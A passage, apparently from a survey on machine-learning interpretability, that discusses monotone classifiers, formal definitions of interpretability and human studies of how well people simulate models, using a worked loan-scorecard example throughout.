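The same section contains no general rule that scores must rise with income or fall with late payments, although Chen and colleagues treat monotonicity as a legal requirement for lending models. A lender could satisfy either kind of rule with a model that no applicant or loan officer can understand.

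### Two evaluations instead of 1,024

Monotonicity makes it much cheaper to find out whether some of the inputs settle a classifier's answer, whatever the other inputs are. Suppose a classifier has fifteen yes/no inputs and we fix five of them. The other ten have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and with an arbitrary classifier we might have to try them all. With a monotone classifier, we set all ten free inputs to 0 and then all ten to 1. Every other combination x lies between these extremes, so

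f(all lowest) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(all highest).

If the two evaluations agree, the other 1,022 combinations must give the same output. The shortcut fails without monotonicity. A classifier that outputs yes only when exactly one of the ten free inputs is 1 outputs no when all ten are 0 or all ten are 1, but yes for ten of the combinations in between.

The loan card works the same way. With the invented pass mark of 20 points, an officer can check whether utilisation above 0.9 guarantees a refusal. The worst values of the other three features give a total of −27 − 3 − 29 − 35 = −94, and the best give −27 + 5 + 8 + 6 = −8. Both totals are below 20, so every such applicant fails. The officer computes only these two sums instead of 36. For utilisation up to 0.1, the lowest and highest totals are −41 and 45, which fall on either side of the pass mark, so low utilisation does not settle the decision by itself.

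Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, turned this check into a method for finding short explanations. Each explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and no feature can be dropped from the set without losing that guarantee. The guarantee covers every possible value of the remaining features, whereas Sun and colleagues' SEV compares an applicant with a single reference case.

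Their example is a formula for student grades. The final score is the larger of 0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H and R, where Q, X, H and R are marks out of 10 for a quiz, an exam, homework and an optional research project. A score of at least 9 earns an A. A student with marks of 10, 10, 5 and 0 scores 9.5. The algorithm frees one feature at a time and compares the grades at that feature's lowest and highest values.

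| Feature freed | Score and grade at lowest | Score and grade at highest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 6.5, C | 9.5, A | keep it fixed |
| Exam | 3.5, E | 9.5, A | keep it fixed |
| Homework | 9, A | 10, A | leave it free |
| Project, with homework still free | 9, A | 10, A | leave it free |

The resulting explanation is that full marks in the quiz and the exam guarantee an A. The search evaluates the model eight times, twice per feature, and needs no access to the model's internals. Listing every such explanation is harder. Marques-Silva and colleagues proved that deciding whether a monotone classifier's number of explanations exceeds half its number of features is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

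On a dataset about bankruptcy risk, Marques-Silva and colleagues' monotone method called the classifier 24 times, while Anchor, an existing method that searches heuristically for a short sufficient condition, called it 1,217 times. For 64% of the cases, Anchor's explanation did not hold for every possible input. The monotone method's explanations had two features on average. The researchers wrote that small sizes like those in their experiments confirm the explanations' interpretability, but they had no human participants and used size as a proxy.

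The method reduces the number of evaluations a computer has to do. A computer can run a network with a million weights twice in almost no time, but nobody could run it even once by hand. Some formal definitions of interpretability rest on reductions in computation of this kind, which do not show that a person understands the model. The method also assumes that the model is monotone. Constrained training can guarantee this, but checking it afterwards may take a lot of computation, and *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) describes the check as generally difficult for the models it covers.

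### Which relationships people learn easily

Psychologists have compared how easily people learn different functions. In a typical experiment, participants repeatedly see a value of x, perhaps as the length of a bar, guess the matching y and then see the right answer. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues reviewed this work in *A rational model of function learning* (2015). People tend to learn increasing relationships more easily than decreasing ones, and decreasing ones more easily than those that change direction. In a 1995 experiment by Byun, the average error was 0.18 for a straight line, 0.28 for a quadratic and 0.68 for a cyclic function.

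People also seem to expect increasing lines before they see any data. In one experiment, each participant's answers became the training examples for the next. Whatever relationship the first participant had seen, later answers tended to converge on the line y = x.

These findings may reflect a preference for straight lines more than for monotonicity. In another of Byun's experiments, all the functions were monotone, so a monotonicity constraint would permit them all, but the average error ranged from 0.15 for a straight line to 0.30 for a logarithm and 0.39 for an S-shaped curve. Other evidence suggests that curvature matters less. In *Memory, perceptual, and motor costs affect the strength of categorical encoding*, participants learned the weights of objects of different sizes. They treated the objects as one family just as strongly when weight rose with size along an S-shaped curve as along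 a straight line. In an earlier study by the same group, participants did not learn objects as a family when the relationship was non-monotone.

Part of the difficulty comes from memory, which a loan officer can relieve by keeping the card in view. Villagrá, Preda and Lucas (2018), in *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation*, trained 322 people on 40 points and asked them to predict 40 more. The average error was 0.10 when the earlier points stayed on the screen and 0.19 when they disappeared. It also varied by function, from 0.11 for a straight line to 0.14 for a curve that rose more and more steeply and 0.24 for a wave. The difference between the line and the curve was not statistically significant, but the wave was harder than both, even with all the points in view. This fits the idea that changes of direction make a function harder to predict, but the wave turned several times,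 so the experiment cannot separate the effect of non-monotonicity from that of complexity in general.

In all these experiments, people had to infer a single relationship from examples. Reading a scorecard is a different task, because the reader is shown the relationships and has to combine several of them.

### What medical experts would follow

There is little direct evidence about how people respond to monotone models. Pazzani and colleagues showed two neurologists 32 rule lists in random order, half of them learned with monotonicity constraints, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each one when screening patients. One neurologist, who had worked on the project for about a year and knew that it aimed at comprehensible rules, gave average ratings of 3.25 without the constraints and 5.56 with them. The other, who had no connection to the project, gave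 averages of 0.25 and 2.38.

The two neurologists' ratings correlated more strongly with the number of monotonicity violations (0.43 and 0.62 in absolute value) than with list length, measured as the number of conditions (0.21 and 0.02). All the lists were short, however, so the study could not show how much length matters over a wider range.

An expert can understand a rule and still be unwilling to follow it. A neurologist who objects that a rule counts ignorance of the date as a sign of health must have understood the rule, so the low ratings may reflect the rules' faults rather than poor comprehension. A 2001 follow-up, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, added a second medical problem, the risk of intellectual disability. The experts were again more willing on average to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the unconstrained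 ones. This study also measured willingness, so it supports a link from monotonicity to acceptance but did not test simulatability.

### A vote nobody can follow and a rule anyone can

A model might take 200 yes/no inputs, give each its own positive weight and approve a case if the total weight of the yes answers reaches a threshold. It is monotone in every input, so two evaluations are enough to check whether a given set of inputs settles the outcome. But a person working out a typical decision by hand would have to look up and add about 100 weights.

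If the person knew that the model was monotone and remembered an approved case whose yes answers were all shared by the new case, they could infer approval without adding anything up. Such comparisons are rare when there are many inputs. Suppose each input is independently equally likely to be 0 or 1. For one input, a ≤ b holds in three of the four possible combinations, so the chance that two random cases are comparable in either direction is at most 2 · (3/4)ⁿ for n inputs. With 200 inputs, that is about 2 in 10²⁵. With four inputs, the exact chance is 57%, so monotonicity is far more useful to a reader when the model is small.

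Anyone with a thermometer can apply a rule that flags patients whose temperature is below 35 °C or above 38 °C, but the rule is not monotone. The two-evaluation check gives the wrong result for it, because the rule flags the lowest and highest temperatures but not 37 °C. Forcing the rule to be monotone in temperature would make it worse, since a monotone rule that flags 34 °C and 40 °C must also flag 37 °C. *Function estimation* reports that people can learn parabolic relationships even from examples, though less easily than straight lines, and people given a written rule don't have to learn it from examples.

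These two cases show that monotonicity is neither sufficient nor necessary for simulatability. People may still follow monotone models better than non-monotone models of the same size and form. Testing this would also require fixing how the features are coded, because monotonicity, like feature count, depends on the coding. If the input is the distance from 36.5 °C instead of the temperature, the rule becomes "flag if the distance is more than 1.5", which is monotone. It flags the same patients, but a nurse now has to do a subtraction before using it.

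## Formal definitions of interpretability and what they take as given

Whether a nurse finds the recoded temperature rule easier to use depends on how reliably that nurse subtracts. A definition of interpretability that covers such cases needs a term for the person. Since 2017, several groups have written definitions that include such a term or could include one, and have used them to derive theorems, rankings of model types and a training penalty. Applying these definitions requires specifying that term, which researchers have so far mostly done by assumption.

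### How much an explanation lowers someone's error

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, judge an explanation by whether it helps its recipient do a task. They call the recipient the target model, M, which can be a person but also a linear model or a decision tree. A procedure gives the target some information I, such as a list of features to consider, and the target becomes M(I). The procedure is δ-interpretable if

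e(M(I)) ≤ δ · e(M),

where e is the expected error on the task. Smaller values of δ are better, and a value above 1 allows the target to get worse. M(I) must also belong to H, the set of functions that the target can carry out. Advice about products of features is useless to a target that can only add up single features, so it does not count.

Their running example, from a study of health insurance costs, has as its target a linear model that sorted diagnoses into 32 groups. The model's average error was 103.64% of mean spending, while a larger model with 264 diagnosis groups had an error of 96.52%. A stepwise procedure selected 19 of the 264 groups, and adding them to the linear model reduced its error to 95.83%, so δ is 95.83/103.64, or 0.925. In another example, the target was an engineer in semiconductor manufacturing, who read a list of at most four rules learned from production data,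 traced a fault to the gas flows and fixed it. The share of wafers outside the specification fell from 20% to 19%, which gives a δ of 0.95.

e(M(I)) measures how well a given user does a given task, so it plays the same role as P(f; U, T) in a formal link. But the inequality contains no regulariser such as sparsity or monotonicity, and in the insurance example the target improved by gaining 19 features. A regulariser can matter only through H. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest studying targets that make simple use of at most seven pieces of information, and one could also restrict H to monotone functions. However, if a researcher builds sparsity into H, a finding that only sparse explanations help the target follows from that choice and is no evidence about people. Dhurandhar and colleagues regard the free choice of target as an advantage, because human capacity is hard to characterise. They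 add that experts may absorb more detail than other people.

The value of δ also depends on how poor the target was at the start. A method for choosing typical examples of handwritten digits had a δ of 0.24, but the target had started with randomly chosen examples. A loan officer's error can also fall without any gain in understanding if the officer copies a score from a screen. Excluding that case requires a definition of H that leaves out copying.

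### Reading a model one step at a time

The series of coefficient changes that Bertsimas and colleagues used to explain linear models is one case of a more general definition. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, assume that people read a model in steps, taking a tree split by split and a linear model coefficient by coefficient. For each model, the researcher specifies which other models lie one step away. A path is a series of such steps from an empty model to the model m, and c(mₖ) is the error of the model reached after k steps. The interpretability loss of m is the loss of its best path:

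L_γ(m) = minimum over all paths to m of Σₖ γᵏ · c(mₖ), with γ > 0.

A lower loss means a more interpretable model, and γ sets how much errors late in a path count relative to early ones. Bertsimas and colleagues proved that when γ is very large, the most interpretable model is the one with the fewest steps, because the weight on each extra step is much larger than the weights before it. The number of steps is the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model and the number of splits in a tree, so both sparsity counts are special cases. When γ is close to zero, the first step counts most, and the most interpretable model is one that someone can build greedily, taking the largest available improvement each time.

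With other values of γ, the loss can distinguish between models that are equally sparse. Bertsimas and colleagues compare two decision trees that classify 50 iris flowers. Each has three splits and makes two errors, but one tree's first split misclassifies many flowers, while the other's is much more accurate. With γ = 1, the tree with the better first split has the lower loss, with nine errors in total across its three successive stages.

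The ranking can change with γ. In the example of a child's age, the path that adds height first has errors of 1.13 and 0.25, while the greedy path has errors of 0.42 and 0.39. The greedy path has the lower loss if

0.42γ + 0.39γ² < 1.13γ + 0.25γ²,

which holds for γ below about 5. Bertsimas and colleagues call the choice between these paths hard and user-specific. In their regression application they set γ to 1, so that the errors at all steps count equally.

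They also let the researcher define a step. The finished loan card is four steps from a blank one if each step adds a feature with all its bands, and 14 if each step sets a single entry, since two of the 16 entries are zero. It is 190 steps away if each step adds or removes one point, an option that Bertsimas and colleagues mention for scoring systems.

The formula has no separate term for monotonicity. Bertsimas and colleagues require the loss of a path to depend only on the errors along it, so a path to a curve that rises and falls has the same loss as a path to a steadily rising one if the errors match. The framework yields a usable constraint, L_γ(m) ≤ ℓ, which has the same form as Ω(f) ≤ t, but it gives no way to convert a value of ℓ into a level of performance by a reader.

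### How much computation an explanation takes

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) compares types of model by how much computation it takes, in the worst case, to answer questions about their decisions. This includes checking whether certain feature values guarantee a decision, finding the smallest set of values that guarantees it, and finding the fewest values that would have to change to reverse it.

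For a scorecard, finding the smallest sufficient set is easy. Suppose an applicant has utilisation of 0.2, an income of 2,500, one payment 30–59 days late and none later than that. The card gives 16 − 3 − 14 + 6 = 5 points, below the invented pass mark of 20. The highest possible score is 45. Holding a feature at this applicant's value lowers that maximum by 10 for utilisation, 8 for income, 22 for the late payment and 0 for the longer delays. To guarantee a refusal, the reductions must total more than 25. No single feature is enough, but the two largest reductions total 32, so the late payment and the utilisation together guarantee a refusal. With a thousand features, a computer would only have to sort the reductions and add them up from the largest.

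Decision trees have no such list, because the effect of one answer depends on the others. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for a single tree. By this measure, scorecards are more interpretable than trees. The order reverses when a fixed number of models vote together. The problem remains NP-hard for trees, but for linear models it becomes so hard that no known method can quickly check even a proposed answer.

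In this theory, sparsity is a limit on the number of trees. If five trees have 100 leaves each, a direct check of whether certain values guarantee the decision may have to examine 100⁵, or ten billion, combinations of leaves. With three trees, the number is a million. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* proves that this check belongs to a class of problems for which the number of trees probably has to stay in the exponent. Monotonicity also reduces the work, and the check by Marques-Silva and colleagues uses it to need only two evaluations. Their result has the form of a formal link because it states what a regulariser guarantees for a given user and task, although the user in this case is a computer.

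These rankings describe how the work grows as models become large, so they help little with a tree of seven splits, whose branches anyone can check by eye. The ranking also depends on the question, and an officer justifying a refusal has a different question from an applicant who wants to reverse it. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) has since covered trees, rule sets and rule lists, while *Additive Models Explained* (2025) and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) cover additive models. Complexity theory cannot determine which questions people ask, or how long people take to answer the ones that are easy for a computer.

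### Two routes to the same answer

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, put the person's reasoning directly into the definition. Let m be the model, let h be a function that represents how the user reasons, and let τ translate the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms. The model is interpretable for that user if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

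Barbiero and colleagues use the term inference equivariance for the agreement between two routes to an answer, which they draw as a square diagram. Either the model computes an answer and someone translates it, or someone translates the input and the user works out the answer.

Suppose a loan officer has learned one rule from experience, which is to accept only applicants who use at most 30% of their credit limits and have no late payments. The table compares this rule with the card for two applicants who have no payments 90 or more days late.

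| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | utilisation 0.95, income 2,500, one payment 30–59 days late | utilisation 0.05, income 12,000, one payment 30–59 days late |
| Compute, then translate | −27 − 3 − 14 + 6 = −38, "refused" | 26 + 5 − 14 + 6 = 23, "accepted" |
| Translate, then reason | "nearly at the limit, one late payment", so "refused" | "hardly any credit used, one late payment", so "refused" |
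| Do the routes agree? | yes | no |

The card's bands allow 5 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, and the officer's rule agrees with the card on 177 of them. The three exceptions have utilisation up to 0.1, one payment 30–59 days late, and an income that is above 7,000 or not stated. Barbiero and colleagues regard interpretability as a matter of degree, so the card is almost fully interpretable for this officer. Yet the rule ignores income, so the officer would wrongly tell applicants that income never matters. An officer who has the card at hand and adds correctly will agree with it on all 180.

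Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, because someone could find a translation and a way of reasoning that make the routes agree. The definition therefore separates interpretable from uninterpretable models only after someone fixes h.

Checking the agreement case by case becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. An image of 10 × 10 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. The loan card was manageable because its bands reduce every possible applicant to 180 cases without losing anything that affects the score. Barbiero and colleagues propose a general version of this, replacing the raw inputs with a smaller set of concepts that keep all the information relevant to the outcome. Ten yes/no concepts have only 1,024 combinations.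 Sparsity reduces the number further, so if the outcome depends on only three of the ten concepts, eight cases are enough.

Barbiero and colleagues state as a theorem that someone can complete the check in fewer steps than the full table requires if and only if such a compression exists and the translation is sound. The translation is sound when the user's words refer to the same things as the model's concepts. But the decision itself, used as a concept, meets these conditions. If the only concept is "refused", predicting the decision from it takes no effort, and everything that needed explaining is in the step from raw inputs to concept. Counting "the value of f" as a single feature has the same problem. Someone still has to check that the model assigns concepts to raw inputs as the user would, and that check again covers all the raw inputs.

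An assumption about form can save even more work than compression. Suppose we know that the model and the user both give each pixel a fixed weight and add up the weights of the black pixels. Then 101 checks are enough, using the blank image and the 100 images with a single black pixel. If the totals agree on those, all the weights agree, and so do the totals for every other image. We can guarantee by design that the model works this way, but we are assuming that the user does too.

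### Sparsity derived and sparsity assumed

In January 2026 much the same team extended the definition in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026). They use "symmetry" for a property that survives some change, such as a translation. They argue that being able to predict a model's output is essential but not enough, so they add three requirements to inference equivariance. Information invariance means that the model works from a compressed version Z of its input X that still contains everything relevant to the outcome Y. Concept-closure invariance means that the model's concepts apply to the same objects as the user's. Structural invariance means that the model has a form the user can reason with, so a user who can only reason about linear relationships needs a linear model.

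They derive sparsity from information invariance. In symbols, the requirement is

I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X), with H(Z) much smaller than H(X),

where H measures how varied a quantity is and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Dropping features that reveal nothing more about the outcome is one way to meet it. Sparsity is therefore a means to an end for Barbiero and colleagues, and not the only means, since they also list neural networks that compress their inputs into a few dense internal variables.

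Sparsity also appears as a property of the user. Barbiero and colleagues describe each user by a class of mental models with structural properties such as linearity, sparsity or monotonicity, which they say "are assumed to be given". The two kinds of sparsity can conflict. Income changes the card's decision in only one corner of the table, but that is enough for information invariance to require the card to keep income. An officer who copes better with three features than with four would need a card without income. The theory requires both conditions and has no rule for choosing between them when no model meets both.

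Their example of structural invariance also depends on an assumption about which mental models people can use. A model takes two yes/no inputs and gives a high probability when exactly one of them is 1. One user, a student, is assumed to reason only with weighted sums. For any weighted sum, the values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The model violates this equality, so it is not interpretable for the student. It is interpretable for a researcher who can also handle sums with a bend in them, because those can represent the model exactly. A real student could memorise the four cases in a minute and predict every output, but the example rules this out because the class of mental models it gives the student contains no tables.

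Barbiero and colleagues call monotonicity a critical requirement in medical risk scoring and conclude that unconstrained neural networks are not interpretable in that field, however accurate they are. But medicine, like lending, can require monotonicity for reasons unrelated to whether a doctor can follow the model.

### From premises about a person to a training penalty

The most developed version, published in June 2026, turns assumptions about a user into regularisers. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, describe a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how strongly each concept applies to a case, and limited capacity for computation. They adopt three premises about what such a user needs and convert each into a penalty, so that training becomes

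minimise L(f) + λ₁C₁ + λ₂C₂ + λ₃C₃.

C₁ penalises disagreement about the meaning of concepts. If the user judges one applicant to be deeper in debt than another, the model must also give that applicant a higher score for "in debt". Only the order matters, so the model's score has to be a monotone function of the user's. This condition applies to the concepts and does not require the final output to rise or fall with any input.

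C₂ penalises outputs that depend on anything other than the concepts. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, and x₁ is the only concept. The output is equally sensitive to both inputs, and the concept accounts for one of them, so C₂ is ½. If the output is 3x₁ instead, C₂ is zero.

C₃ penalises functions that are too complicated for the user. For a user who can understand only straight lines, C₃ is based on the second derivative, which is 0 for 3c + 1 and 2 for c². Barbiero and colleagues list similar conditions for other forms, including a sparse one, in which the output must not change when a particular concept changes. The designer must specify that concept, so the condition differs from a limit such as "any five concepts". They describe sparsity as one possible modelling constraint, not a principle behind all interpretable methods. Their list has no monotone form, but one could be added by comparing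 a function with its running maximum. The two are equal if the function never falls. For the values 1, 4, 2, the running maximum is 1, 4, 4, and the difference of 2 measures the violation.

In small simulations, raising λ₃ from 0.00001 to 10 made a fitted curve progressively straighter. Barbiero and colleagues also found that the penalties enforced the conditions only approximately and only near the training data, whereas building the conditions into the model's architecture guaranteed them everywhere. Both results concern the mathematical conditions and do not establish a value of λ₃ at which a given person can follow the curve.

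These experiments also use substitutes for the user's judgements. To test whether three models that process images and text share the human concept "red", Barbiero and colleagues generated pictures with increasing amounts of red and used the known amounts as the correct order. The models' answers often conflicted with that order and with one another, and two models sometimes gave a different answer when the pictures swapped places. Concepts supplied by a model are therefore an unreliable substitute for a person's. In the experiments with language models, however, a program extracted the concepts.

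Each of the definitions thus has a part that mathematics settles and a part that someone has to supply.

| Definition | What the theory settles | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| δ-interpretability | how to score a fall in error | the functions the recipient can carry out, and the recipient's initial error |
| Interpretability loss | how to compare paths to a model | what counts as a step, and γ |
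| Computational complexity | how fast the work grows with model size | the question, and a reason to let a computer stand in for a reader |
| Inference equivariance | whether the two routes agree | the user's way of reasoning, and the translation |
| Four symmetries | whether a model fits a given user | the user's class of mental models |
| Standard Interpretable Model | how to turn premises into penalties | the user's concept judgements, the functions the user can follow, and the weights λ |

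Barbiero and colleagues consider this a strength because interpretability differs between users, so a theory of it should take the user as a parameter. Different premises then give different but consistent theories, just as different postulates give different geometries. They add that researchers can check by mathematics or measurement whether a model meets the conditions, but should use studies with people to assess whatever depends on the user.

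The reply answers the objection that a formal definition must ignore differences between people. It is also a reasonable division of labour, because checking whether a function is linear does not require a user study. But a formal link needs both parts, because a proof that a model is linear in 20 concepts implies nothing about an officer's performance until someone has shown that the officer can work with such functions.

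### Whether the trade-off with accuracy is an artefact

Barbiero and colleagues draw a further conclusion from the Standard Interpretable Model, that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "is an artefact of model design". Their own analysis gives a reason for doubt. Let Z be the input, C the user's concepts and Ŷ the best prediction that uses only those concepts and only functions the user can follow. Then

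I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z).

Each restriction can remove information about the outcome but cannot add any. If the concepts leave out something relevant, a model that uses only those concepts must predict worse than the best unrestricted model.

Their solution is to add a second component, called a residual, that has access to everything in the input:

f(z) = F(c(z)) + r(z).

F is the interpretable part and r can be any neural network. The method trains F on its own and trains r only to supply what F misses, so switching off r recovers exactly the model that F would have been without it. The method also encourages the whole model to respond to a change in a concept the same way F does.

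Suppose a lender adds such a residual to the loan card. The card gives applicant B 23 points, and a network that reads bank transactions subtracts 10, so the application fails with 13. The officer can still compute the 23 and knows that a second late payment would subtract 15 more points, but cannot predict the decision. The full model also violates one of the three premises, that fixing the concepts fixes the output, because the network might subtract nothing from another applicant with identical concepts, who would then pass.

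The experiments are consistent with this analysis. Barbiero and colleagues trained five small language models, each with 4 to 10 million parameters, on simple stories. One was an ordinary model, and the other four used 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The model restricted to concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary model. Adding a residual closed most of the gap. Two of the models with residuals came "within a small factor" of the ordinary model, and the one with the isolated residual had the lowest perplexity of the four concept models. Their abstract makes the stronger claim that such models match the ordinary one. Switching off the residual returned perplexity to roughly the level of the concepts-only model.

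Isolating the residual let users keep most of their ability to steer the model through its concepts. With an unconstrained residual, changing a concept had only about a third of the effect on the output that it had in the concepts-only model, and isolating the residual roughly doubled that effect. If interpretability means having a readable component that influences the output in a known way, the experiments show that it can be achieved with a much smaller loss of accuracy than the concepts-only model suggests. The concepts-only model's loss of accuracy still applies if interpretability means that a person can work out the output.

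A larger vocabulary might reduce that drawback, but a user can inspect only a limited number of concepts. Steerling-8B, a language model built around concepts, has about 33,000 concepts that people can name. Barbiero and colleagues found that its predictions depended almost entirely on around 500 of them, which they still consider too many for a person to inspect. Masking all but the 16 most active concepts made its predictions worse.

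Some tasks involve hardly any trade-off. Poretschkin's two loan cards ranked borrowers almost equally well, and Pazzani and colleagues' monotonicity constraints did not reduce accuracy. In terms of the inequality, these restrictions removed almost nothing relevant. Whether accuracy falls therefore depends on how much of the predictive information the user's concepts can express, whatever the architecture. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, also describe a trade-off, in which interpretability is a deliberate modelling choice that competes with a model's ability to represent complicated functions. They compare interpretability to the length of a model's description. That length depends on the language used, so a physicist who has a word for a complicated quantity can give a short description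 of a model that others would need much more text to describe.

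## Whether simpler models are easier for people to understand

A short description of a model is useful to a physicist only if it helps them do something with the model. Barbiero and colleagues leave the question of whether it helps to studies with people. Researchers have run several such studies on the size of models and explanations, and the results depend on what participants had to do.

### What participants have to do

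Forward simulation means working out a model's output, such as an applicant's score on the loan card. In counterfactual simulation, also called a "what if" question, a loan officer might be asked whether a refusal would change if utilisation fell to 0.2. A test of error detection would include an applicant whose score on the card is badly wrong and record whether the officer notices. Opinions are the easiest to collect. Researchers can ask the officer whether the card is clear or how confident they feel.

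People's ratings of explanations are a poor guide to how well they can predict a model's outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of models that classified film reviews or people's incomes, first without explanations and then with them. The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. These ratings did not predict correct answers to "what if" questions. On the income data, a one-point increase in rating was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and 5.3 percentage points, so there may be no relationship.

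One of the five types of explanation combined the other four. Students rated it among the best, but on the income data it raised their accuracy by only 0.3 points, while a list of five weighted features alone raised it by 11. Both estimates have a margin of about 10 points either way.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes predicting a model's outputs as only one component of understanding it. In the paper's experiment, participants predicted less well when the explanations were moderately less correct, but further losses of correctness made little difference. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well.

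### Chunks and formulas

Miller's limit on what people can hold in mind applies to the number of chunks, however much each one contains. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, illustrate this with the string CIAFBINSA, which is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. This grouping reduces nine letters to three chunks only for someone who already knows the agencies. Lage and colleagues conclude that psychology supports some limit on size, but that researchers need experiments with machine learning explanations to find out how sparse they should be.

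Research on how people learn categories gives a more exact measure. Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) examines why some concepts are harder to learn than others. Participants saw pictures of "amoebas" that differed in two-valued features, such as the shape and size of the nucleus, and had to learn which ones belonged to a species. Species were harder to learn the higher their Boolean complexity, which is the length of the shortest formula that picks out the members using "and", "or" and "not", counted as the number of times the formula mentions a feature.

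Let U stand for high utilisation and L for a late payment. The rule "refuse if U and L" mentions features twice. The rule "refuse if exactly one of U and L is true" needs four mentions, as in "(U and not L) or (L and not U)". A penalty on the number of features is the same for both rules, but Feldman's result implies that people would find the second much harder to learn. Adding a third feature to the first rule, D for a high debt ratio, gives "refuse if U and L and D", which has three mentions and so is simpler than the second rule by Feldman's measure, even though it uses more features.

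Feldman's result supports penalising the length of a rule instead of the number of features it uses. His later review, *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning*, argues that people look for the simplest category that fits the examples. Most theories at the time held that people store the examples themselves. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called Feldman's original result important but asked how far it would extend beyond Boolean concepts. Feldman's participants, like those in the function-learning experiments, had to discover the rule from examples, whereas a loan officer who is told to refuse when exactly one of two conditions holds only has to check both.

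Lage and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Lombrozo as finding that people prefer explanations that are both simple and probable. But the explanations people prefer may not be the ones they use best, and some evidence favours longer ones. Lage and colleagues also cite work from 2013 in which participants needed complete explanations to form accurate mental models of a recommendation system, and two studies in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable. Pazzani and colleagues found that the length of a rule list had little to do with two neurologists' willingness to follow it. A short rule may leave out a sign that an expert considers essential.

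### Size and time

People can be expected to follow a tree with five nodes more easily than one with 5,000. Lage and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of complexity matter most, so that researchers would know what to penalise. They wrote sets of rules by hand that recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so that no participant could have prior knowledge of the subject. A typical rule was that if the weather was rainy and the alien was grumpy, the alien should get food from certain groups. With the rules in view, participants chose a recommendation, checked one, or judged whether changing one condition would affect whether the recommendation suited the alien.

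Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, excluding the others mainly because they had failed the practice questions. In separate experiments they varied the length of the rule sets, the number of new concepts and the number of times each condition appeared. A new concept, which they call a cognitive chunk, was a combination of conditions that recurred in several lines. They either named and defined it or wrote it out wherever it occurred. The table shows the estimated effect on the time taken to reach a correct answer.

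| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each line's output | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more chunk | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Chunks written out in full instead of named | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

The two effects of chunks were statistically significant in both settings. The two effects of length were significant in only one, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to prioritise accuracy over speed, so participants probably compensated for harder rules by taking longer. Participants also rated the slower rule sets as harder to use, but they may have disliked slow tasks because online workers earn more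 per hour when they finish sooner.

In the 2019 experiments, a new chunk added about as much time as five or six extra lines. This is an estimate of one of the weights between different kinds of parts that, as Räz had noted, no theory determines, but the estimate is not stable. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the experiments, found that extra length added 3.3 to 3.8 seconds per step and a new chunk added 4.6 to 8.4 seconds, a ratio of about two to one or less. The 2019 design may also exaggerate the difference, because participants had to work through every chunk to get the answer but could skip lines that did not apply.

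Lage and colleagues expected named chunks to save readers time, but found that they took readers longer. They suggest that separate definitions made the rules harder to scan. This fits Miller's point about chunks, since "CIA" helps only people who already know it, and the participants had not seen these concepts before. A lender who replaced two late-payment counts with a new "reliability index" would shorten the card but might slow down its readers, at least until they learned the index.

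In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) measured a model's size by counting the operations a computer performs when it runs the model on a given input. In one of their decision trees, an input that reached a leaf after five splits needed 17 operations, and one that reached a leaf after ten splits needed 32.

One study asked 1,000 people to work out the outputs of three models by hand and analysed the answers of 930. The models were a decision tree, a logistic regression with at most five features, and a neural network with three hidden units. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet that led them through each multiplication and addition. Participants then had to say what would happen if one input changed slightly, without space to repeat the calculation. Every answer was yes or no, so guessing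 would be right about half the time.

| Model | Output correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Researchers commonly treat both trees and logistic regression as interpretable, and Slack and colleagues take the results as support for this view. But the scores for logistic regression are low. If everyone either worked out the output or guessed, its score of 64% means that only about 27% of participants worked it out, compared with 54% for the tree. Most of these participants were unable to work through a small linear model even with a worksheet, or were unwilling to do so for the payment.

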